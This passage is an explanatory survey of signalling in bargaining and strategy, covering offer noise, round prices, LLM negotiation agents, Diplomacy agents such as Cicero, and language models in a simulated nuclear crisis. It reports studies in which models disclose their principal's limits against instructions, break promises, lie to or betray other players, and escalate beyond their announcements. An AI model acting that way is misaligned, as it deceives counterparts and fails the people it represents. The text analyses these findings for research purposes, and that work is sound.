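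The formula reduces the noise to zero in the last round, which would make ε infinite, so Rani never lets the noise fall below 0.05, on a scale where the possible limits run from 0 to 1. With Rani's setting of Δ = 1, the last round alone still adds 20 to ε. A set of offers could then be up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely under one limit as under another, which is no protection in practice. For limits only $300 apart, the last round adds 1, a factor of 2.7. The noise can therefore blur small differences between limits, but the guarantee does not prevent a seller from distinguishing a buyer with a $3,000 limit from one with a $6,000 limit. Rani acknowledges that the total ε may be large and relies on the attack results as practical evidence.

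A second weakness is that the agent in the experiments clipped its offers at its limit, whereas the proof assumes that it clips them at a public ceiling at or above the limit. In the last round, the planned offer equals the limit and the noise is as likely to raise it as to lower it, so clipping puts half of all last-round offers exactly on the limit. A seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer would keep seeing the same highest offer.

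Even in a single negotiation, an observer could guess that the last-round offer is the limit. In negotiations that go to the last round, this guess would be exactly right half the time and within the study's $300 tolerance another 34% of the time. The 34% is how often the noise lowers the planned offer by less than one standard deviation. The guess would therefore succeed 84% of the time. Rani's attackers did much worse, perhaps because many negotiations ended earlier.

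Rani recommends clipping at a public ceiling instead. That would satisfy the proof's assumption, but if the planned offers stay the same, about half of the last-round offers would be more than the buyer can pay. To avoid this, the agent would have to plan to stop well below its limit and would lose some deals it could have afforded.

The attack results are also weaker evidence for the defence than they look. The first three attackers were trained on offers from the old policy and tested on offers from the new one, so some of their errors came from outdated training. Rani's adaptive attacker, which was meant to correct for this, reached 34.1%, and Rani takes this as a sign that the defence is robust. But it did worse than the random forest that had not adapted, so its result can't show how well a strong attacker would do after adapting. A better test would retrain all three original attackers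 on randomised offers and report the best result.

### How long an answer takes

Rani's method randomises the offers but not the agent's reply times, which can also reveal a limit. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) reports that buyers and sellers on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. These decisions are close because the offer is near the person's limit. A seller who accepts $80 at once would probably have taken less, and one who takes a day to refuse it probably came close to accepting.

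*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) found that buyers in laboratory bargaining rejected an offer more slowly when rejecting it meant giving up more. A seller could use this delay to infer what the item is worth to the buyer, so buyers have a reason to control their timing. Some did, but only under certain conditions.

Observers don't always draw the right conclusion. Cotet and colleagues found that a slow refusal on eBay made buyers less likely to try a slightly higher offer, although it should have encouraged them to. The link between timing and offer size was also only half as strong for refusals as for acceptances, so buyers could infer less from the timing of a refusal.

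These studies covered people. The response time of a language model that reasons before it answers could also reveal when a decision was close, if close decisions make it reason for longer. Its owner could prevent this by sending every reply after a fixed delay.

### What a round number suggests

The form of an offer can be a signal even when its amount hardly matters. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied eBay listings that let buyers propose a lower price. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than items listed at nearby precise prices did, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Buyers evidently took a round price to mean that the seller would bargain.

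Buyers were right to treat a round asking price as a sign that the seller would accept less. Backus and colleagues report that sellers who used round prices were more likely to accept a given offer and made less aggressive counter-offers when they refused. Buyers were also more likely to look at these sellers' listings. The data came from 10.5 million listings of collectibles, such as coins and stamps, priced between $50 and $550.

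Choosing $200 over $198 costs a seller almost nothing, so the researchers treat roundness as cheap talk. Such a signal can stay informative if different sellers want different things. Suppose that a precise price leads to a sale at price p with probability q, and that a round one lowers the sale price by 10% and raises the probability of a sale by 20%. A seller to whom the unsold item is worth v does better with the round price if

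1.2q × (0.9p − v) > q × (p − v)

which simplifies to v < 0.4p. Sellers who have little use for the item gain from looking flexible, and the others gain from looking firm. Neither group has a reason to imitate the other. (The example assumes that sale prices fall by as much as offers do.)

Items with round prices might also differ from other items in ways that are visible to buyers but not to researchers. To separate the effect of roundness from that of the items, Backus and colleagues used British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site. The site converted prices to dollars, so American buyers saw a price of £100 as an uneven number. The researchers compared how American and British buyers reacted to the same kinds of listings and concluded that roundness itself had an effect.

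An AI agent that rounds prices out of habit may therefore attract lower offers unintentionally. A buying agent can make the same mistake, because sellers in the eBay study responded more aggressively to buyers who opened with a round number. An agent that always calculates prices to the cent may instead look firm and put buyers off when its owner would have preferred a quick sale. The study doesn't show how strong these effects are for AI agents. Its listings date from 2012 and 2013, and buyers who know that a program set the price may care less about whether it is round.

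### What language models give away

Some language models state outright the limit of the person they represent. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models negotiate on a person's behalf over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Depending on the model, they disclosed the person's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu tested the effect of disclosure with a simple rule-based agent. It normally captured 70% of the available gain, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence stating its limit and kept its strategy unchanged.

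The size of this loss results from the test's design, in which the other party was a script that offered exactly the disclosed limit and then refused to move. The study also didn't count proposing an amount as disclosure, so its disclosure rates exclude anything the models revealed through their offers.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the offers themselves by having four small OpenAI models, all older than today's best, bargain with copies of themselves over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more, but neither knew the other's limit. Sellers running on three of the models often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. Buyers on all four typically opened at $225,000, while people who had done the same task opened close to $230,000, the midpoint between the two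 limits. People also settled at about $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain.

The models' opening offers also revealed little about how strong their position was. When Shah and colleagues gave one side more time or a better alternative to the deal, most models hardly changed their openings. Sellers in a weak position still opened high, up to $235,000. It would be a mistake to read such an opening as confidence, because the same model would have opened high in a strong position too. The study can't show whether openings vary with the agent's limit, since every negotiation used the same two limits.

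An agent's opening offer can reveal its private information. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts that specified a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether to expect high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40. The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. When buyers made the first offer, those expecting high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those expecting low demand asked for 41.6. A seller could usually tell from the first request which level of demand the buyer expected.

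The two kinds of buyer seem to have made these requests for different reasons. A buyer who expects low demand benefits if the seller knows it, because the buyer can then argue for a lower payment. Liang and Xu classified the models' written reasoning and found that low-demand buyers tried to signal their situation in 64.7% of their turns on average, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. Many low-demand buyers intended the small request as a signal. High-demand buyers had a reason to hide their demand, but their reasoning showed an attempt to pass for low-demand buyers in only 13.8% of turns. Most seem to have asked for about 78 units because they expected to sell that many, and what the seller could learn from the request was a side effect.

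This openness may not be a mistake, since the economic theory that Liang and Xu used as a benchmark also has buyers reveal their type from the start under some conditions. But the theory predicts more imitation when buyers are impatient, and the models imitated least in that case. The models' requests apparently did not account for how much they would reveal.

Sellers who made the first offer revealed nothing about the buyer's demand, since they didn't know it, but they also missed a chance to learn it. On average they proposed 60.5 units, close to the average of the two cases. A seller could instead propose terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and infer the buyer's demand from the response.

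### Do other agents take advantage?

Information about an agent's limit harms the agent only if the other side uses it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this by telling some agents the other side's exact limit, while the rest knew only the range it came from. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice or soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

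Economic theory predicts that an agent who knows both limits will take most of the gain, but the opposite happened with all five models.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The offers help explain why. Suppose a seller of rice won't go below $1.80, but the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. The buyer may open by offering $1.25, which the seller can't accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. The uninformed agents' opening offers worked like a commitment to a tough position,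 although the agents had made none.

The messages sent with the offers caused only part of the uninformed agents' advantage. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from negotiations between GPT-5.2 agents, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, but the uninformed seller's hardly changed. The result may depend on the set-up, because each model negotiated only against itself and the two ranges of limits never overlapped.

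A similar failure appeared in a more complicated negotiation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. In their written reasoning, these agents identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but they didn't reliably get better terms. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had it. The informed sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return.

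An agent that fails to exploit its opponent's limit may have misread the offers, or it may have read them correctly and bargained badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell which. Its agents face a simulated opponent whose hidden limit and behaviour the researchers know exactly. The agent has to infer the limit from prices and messages in one condition, receives the best possible estimate from that evidence in a second, and receives the true limit in a third. If the agent does much better in the second condition than in the first, that points to poor inference. If it still falls short when it knows the limit, it is bargaining badly. The experiments by Cosentino and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that poor bargaining is often the problem.

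Relying on this weakness would be unwise, because ordinary training for profit can make an agent much better at exploiting its counterpart. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit. When the model was a buyer that knew the seller's limit, training lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain. One training method produced a seller that charged an untrained buyer more, on average, than the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Training also made the model's claims about its own limit less honest. The experiment doesn't show that training reverses the uninformed side's advantage, because this model hadn't shown that advantage before training.

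Agents can also profit from the other side's limit without estimating it. In Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five frontier models played 15,000 negotiations against one another. The best strategies opened aggressively, conceded in measured steps and waited. Suppose a buyer faces one seller who needs at least $40 and another who needs at least $80, and doesn't know which is which. If the buyer opens at $85, it pays $85 to both. If it bids $50 first and $85 later, the first seller may accept $50 and the second will accept $85. The buyer learns about each seller's limit from the same answer that settles the price.

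Models that conceded quickly had the worst results as buyers, with the smallest share of the gain and the fewest deals. According to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), an agent can get better outcomes by demanding more from opponents known to concede easily, and by estimating their deadline to judge whether stalling will work. Rani's defence doesn't cover an agent that exploits its opponent this way, because it assumes an observer who watches the offers without influencing them.

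### An automated offer in court

Contract law generally judges an offer by what a reasonable person would take it to mean, so an agent's offer can bind its owner to a price the owner never wanted. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) considered when a mistake can excuse a party to a contract made by programs. After a software error at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program made sales at about 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, but a majority of the court held it liable. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that, under the majority's test, Quoine needed to show that B2C2's programmer, at some point between writing the program and the formation of the contract,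 knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of the mistake. Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* reports that the dissenting judge, Mance, would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. The majority's rule gives little help to the owner of an agent that accidentally makes an unusually generous offer, unless the people behind the other program foresaw the mistake or should have.

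## What does the game Diplomacy show about reading moves as promises?

In the board game Diplomacy, players rarely get far without help from their rivals, but nothing obliges anyone to keep a promise. One version forbids messages, so players can make and interpret promises only through their moves. Researchers have built AI agents for both this version and the one that allows messages.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces, and a player who holds 18 wins. On each turn, all the players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each support adds 1. An attacker needs more strength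 than the defender, and luck plays no part.

Players may support anyone's units, including a rival's. The supporting unit must be able to reach the province in question, and it gives up its own move. Its order must also match the other player's order exactly, or it has no effect.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how people communicate in the version of the game without messages. Players declare war by positioning units to attack, propose alliances by supporting another power's units, and propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland. Some games also accept impossible orders, which have no effect on the board, so other players can safely read them as messages.

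### One army, two messages

Suppose France moves its army from Paris to Burgundy, with support from its army in Marseille. France wants to get there before a German army does, because Burgundy borders both of those French centres. But Burgundy also borders Munich, so Germany now sees a French army next to one of its own centres.

Under the rules alone, the move poses little danger to Munich. The army in Marseille can't reach Munich, so it can't support an attack there. If France has no other unit nearby, it can attack Munich next turn with a strength of only 1, and a single German army could hold it off. Germany's view of French intentions depends on how often it thinks a peaceful France would make this move. If Germany thinks a peaceful France would make it 50% of the time and a France planning an attack would make it 90% of the time, seeing the move multiplies its estimate of the odds that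 France is planning an attack by 1.8. If Germany forgets that France has Paris to protect and assumes a peaceful France would make the move only 10% of the time, it multiplies those odds by 9.

On the next turn, an order to the same army can look like an offer. Germany has an army in the Ruhr, and nobody owns the supply centre in Belgium. France orders its army in Burgundy to support a German move from the Ruhr to Belgium. If Germany has ordered that move, its army arrives with a strength of 2 and beats an unsupported English fleet. If Germany has ordered something else, the support has no effect, but Germany still sees it and will probably take it for an offer of alliance.

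France may have made this offer only to keep England out of Belgium, even though giving up a move to make it looks like a costly signal. In that case, France has promised nothing beyond this turn, and Germany would be wrong to leave Munich empty because of the offer.

### Agents that learned from people

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, an agent that learned to imitate people from a collection of more than 150,000 human games. Its input included the previous turn's orders as well as the board, because those orders help show who is allied with whom. The team then trained a second version further by self-play.

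The researchers measured how well players cooperated by counting how often players supported another power's units. They called such a support effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column of the table combines the two measures.

| Players | Supports that went to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective supports for others per 1,000 supports |
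|---|---|---|---|
| People, with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| People, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

People supported one another about equally often with and without messages, but without messages their support was only a third as likely to make a difference. Some of the ineffective supports were probably failed attempts to match an ally's order, and others may have been gestures. After self-play, DipNet supported other players more often, but fewer of those supports helped anyone. Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet only against other programs, so their results don't show whether people could understand its moves.

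Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, added planning. Their agent, SearchBot, starts with a network trained to imitate people and uses it to list the most likely orders for each power. It simulates the next few turns for different combinations of these orders, assuming that everyone will play like the network after the current turn. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own choice. Since every candidate comes from the imitation network, SearchBot chooses among moves people might plausibly make.

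SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website. Seven equally good players would each average a seventh of the points, or 14.3%, but SearchBot averaged 26.6%. It ranked 17th of 901 players.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of SearchBot's games. In one, SearchBot played Russia, and its orders in 1903 looked to Goff like Russia and Turkey successfully signalling an alliance. Two years later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, which Turkey also borders. Goff thought an army would have been tactically better and would not have tipped off the Turkish player.

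SearchBot had no alliance to betray, because it chose its orders one turn at a time and kept no record of allies. It may still have intended its earlier orders to look friendly. The imitation network takes the last movement orders into account, so a simulated Turkey could respond well to a friendly order, and SearchBot would then rate that order more highly. The test from Ward and colleagues could show whether SearchBot intended this, by fixing the simulated Turkey's response and checking whether SearchBot still chooses the same order. Even if SearchBot was trying to win Turkey's cooperation, it had made no promise to stay friendly that a Turkish player could rely on.

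The simulated players were also too forgiving. The network's input includes only the latest orders, so an attack soon stops affecting their moves, whereas people hold grudges. Gray and colleagues suggest this may be one reason SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop a leader. In another game, SearchBot attacked Austria, gave up and then attacked again, and Goff rated its play 3 out of 10.

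### An agent that learned alone

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. The only other player in that version is an enemy, so neither side needs to understand an ally.

The seven-player game went differently. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, where 14.3% would again be an equal share.

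| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly even among agents that had learned by the same method, much as Hanabi agents do in cross-play. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that allies often have to decide who attacks and who supports. Suppose two players want to take a province together. If each expects the other to support, both move in with a strength of 1 and block each other. If each expects the other to attack, both support a move that nobody makes. Agents from separate training runs can fail in these ways because each run can settle on a different division of labour.

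These scores don't show whether the other agents misread DORA or DORA misread them. Three expert players who later reviewed its games saw signs that DORA misread other players. One thought its support orders indicated its aims well, but that it failed to allow for vindictiveness. Another noted that it attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

### Keeping close to human play

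In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the researchers combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. Each simulated player tries to maximise

u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score and τ is a policy that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy π departs from τ, and λ sets the price of departing. The planning method repeats its calculation many times, and the policy approaches

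π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the average score that action a would have earned. This resembles the observer's model in inverse planning, with 1/λ in place of β and human habit as an extra factor.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 99% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time, and the strange one would raise the expected score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, a player picks the strange move 1.2% of the time. This rises to 7% with λ at 0.01, and with λ at 0.0001 the player practically always picks the strange move.

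The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it uses 0.0001 for its own moves. The formula therefore barely penalizes it for choosing moves that people rarely make. Its moves probably stay readable mainly because it predicts human-like responses. Supporting another player's move is worthless unless that player orders it, and Diplodocus predicts that others will order the kinds of moves people usually make. The formula has no term for what other players believe, so any ability to signal comes from the human games and from how its simulated opponents respond.

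The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. BRBot, another entrant, had learned the best reply to a policy that imitates people.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 entrants with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
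| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The averages have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so they are convincing evidence of a gap between DORA and Diplodocus but not between BRBot and Diplodocus. In the same review, which concealed the agents' names, all three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about how well it signalled. One wrote that Diplodocus-Low proposed alliances "in very human ways", while another complained about its meaningless supports. The third liked its signals but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and so sometimes abandoned a partner before either had gained anything.

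BRBot had a different fault. According to one expert, it kept signalling that it wanted to work with every other power. If an agent makes the same offer to everyone, the other players can't tell from the offer whose side the agent will take.

### Cicero's words and plans

In the version of Diplomacy that allows talking, players negotiate privately before each turn, and their agreements aren't binding. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics*, a study of people and language models, notes that long-term trust can therefore be critical to success. Cicero, which Meta's researchers entered in an online league in 2022, was the first agent to reach human level in this version. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

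Cicero planned its own orders and predicted what its partner might do. A language model then wrote a message to fit those planned moves, which the researchers called intents. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, it might ask Italy for that support. The researchers had Cicero base its messages on the orders it actually meant to give. This made it more honest and better at coordinating, but it could also reveal an attack to the victim, so they added filters to reduce that risk.

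To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the plans behind them. They couldn't use the orders players eventually gave as labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. They therefore trained the labelling model on games in which players seemed truthful about their orders, and showed it each conversation only up to the message it was labelling.

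In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the state of the game but not the plan. The 7% judged inconsistent could mislead a partner even though Cicero had no plan to deceive anyone.

Cicero's plans could also change after it sent a message. It recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest ones. Suppose it tells Germany that it will support a move into Belgium, and England then makes a better offer. Cicero may now plan to take Belgium with England's help. The message to Germany was honest when Cicero sent it, but Germany still believes it unless Cicero sends a correction.

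### How much did talking help?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. They had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with three of the seven able to send messages. In each game, these three sent either full messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The better of the first two kinds added an average of 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But copies of Cicero may already predict each other well without messages, so the test could understate how much messages help in games with people.

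The researchers also ran 24 games between people and Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of talks, players entered the orders they intended to give. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero won much more by playing well than by persuading others to help it.

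Players in these games labelled the messages they sent and received as true or lies. A program separately looked for broken commitments by comparing the moves mentioned in messages with the final orders. Each percentage in the table is a share of the messages sent in that direction.

| Messages | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie | Program found a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
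| Cicero to people | 14.4% | not recorded | 0.8% |
| People to people | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| People to Cicero | not recorded | 5.3% | 1.2% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected one another, although the detection program found only half as many broken commitments in Cicero's messages as in theirs. Players knew they were facing an AI and became good at identifying it, so some of the suspicion may reflect distrust of machines. About half of the broken commitments the program reported were false alarms, and it couldn't detect lies about alliances or other players. The figures don't prove that most of the suspicion was unfounded.

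The messages between people are more revealing because the senders said which ones were lies. They admitted to 45. Recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were admitted lies, and choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three. Unless many senders hid their lies from the researchers, most of the messages that recipients suspected were not lies.

### Agreements that others can enforce

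Explicit agreements can remove some of this uncertainty. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents that made contracts about joint plans outperformed agents that couldn't. But groups of these agents were vulnerable to members that broke their agreements. The advantage of breaking a contract became much smaller when agents were inclined to punish those that did.

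The threat of punishment works best when there is time left to carry it out. For example, a player who gains 4 points by breaking an agreement and then loses 1 point per turn to the victim's retaliation still comes out ahead if fewer than four turns remain. The victim can also punish a breach without knowing why it happened, so an agent that changed its plan for a good reason may suffer as much as one that lied from the start. A contract at least settles what each side promised, which a friendly move in the game without messages never does.

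### How often do language models keep their word?

DipNet, SearchBot, DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero all needed special training to play Diplomacy. By 2025, general language models could play the full game, including messages, without such training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models did best but that smaller ones still played adequately. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the most successful models learned to lie to other players and betray them.

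An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), measured how often models broke different kinds of promises. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept a larger share of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They also betrayed their immediate neighbours more often than they betrayed other players.

The paper calls these broken promises betrayals, but changed plans and mistakes could produce much the same pattern. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write an order that matches its partner's exactly, and the partner may change its move. A model can often keep a promise of neutrality by acting elsewhere. Neighbours also have more chances to get in each other's way.

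Experiments outside Diplomacy have found similar rates. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) told each model that it had publicly announced an action and how many other agents had announced theirs, then asked it to choose. The nine models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The paper calls this lying, but the prompt supplied the announcement, so the result shows how readily the models break their word, not whether they would make a promise they already planned to break. The models in these studies are also well behind today's best. Gaps between words and actions also appear when language models play out nuclear crises.

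### Deceit, changed plans and imagined promises

Suppose Germany expects France to support its move into Belgium, and France attacks Belgium instead. Germany sees the same attack in each of these cases:

| What happened | France's plan when it last communicated | What France communicated |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deceit | Attack Belgium | "I will support you" |
| Changed plan | Support Germany | "I will support you" |
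| Imagined promise | No plan to support Germany this turn | Nothing about this turn, though it supported Germany on the last one |

To tell deceit from a changed plan, researchers need to record what an agent plans before it speaks. *When Agents Lie* (2026) does this in repeated games played by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, comparing each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. An agent breaks a commitment if its action differs from its announcement, and the breach counts as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the plan.

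This measure can still count an error as deceit. When Cicero's language model worded a message badly, the message differed from the plan even though no part of Cicero had selected it to mislead anyone. To show deceit, an experimenter would also have to check whether the agent sent the false message because of what it would lead the recipient to believe.

Such records don't include imagined promises, because the agent announced nothing, so researchers would have to ask the observer. Before each turn's orders are revealed, every player could write down what they think each rival has promised them. The researchers could then compare these notes with the messages and the rivals' recorded plans. In the version without messages, the notes would show which moves players take for promises, and the recorded plans would show how often the agents had planned to do what they were thought to have promised.

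## When do AI moves in a simulated crisis read as threats?

Governments in a crisis interpret one another's military moves much as Diplomacy players do, but without rules that limit what each army can do. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines how leaders misread these moves. Leaders tend to see another state's actions as more planned than they are, and as aimed at them. Leaders who know their own country means no harm also find it hard to believe that others fear it, so they mistake a neighbour's precautions for hostility.

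*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal that a government can use when it wants others to believe a threat. It can tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it backs down, such as making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

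### One mobilisation, two meanings

Suppose North and South share a border and neither wants a war. A state loses 3 points if it mobilises its army. The table shows how many points a state loses if its neighbour attacks.

| | Attacker has not mobilised | Attacker has mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has not mobilised | 60 | 100 |
| Defender has mobilised | 20 | 60 |

North thinks there is a 10% chance that South will attack without mobilising first. If North does nothing, it expects to lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 points. If it mobilises, it expects to lose 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5, so it mobilises, although it is 90% sure that South is peaceful.

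Mobilising lowers North's loss in an attack from 60 to 20, but it also raises South's loss from 60 to 100 if North attacks. South can work out both effects from the military facts, but its response depends on what it infers about North's intentions.

South had put the chance of an attack at 5%. At that probability it would still do nothing, because it expects to lose 5 points that way and 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 by mobilising. But suppose South assumes that a hostile North would mobilise 90% of the time and a peaceful one 45% of the time. Seeing North mobilise then doubles the odds that it is hostile, which raises South's estimate to 9.5%. South now expects to lose 9.5 points by doing nothing and 8.7 by mobilising, so it mobilises too. This raises North's expected loss from 6 points to 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 9, even before North considers what South's mobilisation might mean.

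If South had realised that a frightened, peaceful North would mobilise as often as a hostile one, its estimate would have stayed at 5% and it would have done nothing. South may also have mistaken the 3 points North spent on protection for a sunk-cost signal of resolve.

### Words and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

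On each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next action, and then made a public announcement and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave them, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action. The announcements, which Payne calls signals, therefore couldn't warn the other side about the current turn. They could only build or damage the reputation of the side that made them.

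Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points. By this measure, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. The last two columns of the table show how often rivals rated a model's announcements as highly credible or not credible.

| Model | Action matched | Action went further | Action fell short | Highly credible | Not credible |
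|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

Rivals also judged whether a model would follow through on its stated aims. They rated Claude's resolve as highly credible 46% of the time, GPT-5.2's 51% of the time and Gemini's 26% of the time.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when they scored below 200, a range that covers conventional war and the mildest nuclear options. Between 200 and 500, they matched 27% of the time and went further than announced 70% of the time. Above 500, they matched 40% of the time and went further 60% of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exceeding the announcement when the stakes were high.

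The scoring explains part of this change. A model that announced a formal protest (3 points) and then sent troops over the border (50 points) counted as keeping its word. From 175 points upwards, every step on the scale except the last is at least 75 points, so a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action also has an effect, because a high-scoring action leaves more room for the announcement to score lower than higher. But regardless of the sorting, Claude's actions scored on average 27 points higher than its announcements, and GPT-5.2's scored 8 points lower.

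The gap between a model's words and actions is only indirect evidence about unintended signals. Even when a model announces a limited strike and carries it out as announced, its rival may still mistake the strike for the start of an all-out war. A large gap may also be deliberate, as when a model announces restraint to mislead its rival and then attacks. Finding unintended signals would require comparing a model's reasons for acting with what its rival concluded. Payne recorded the models' private reasoning and their assessments of each other, so this may be possible.

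### Restraint that looked like weakness

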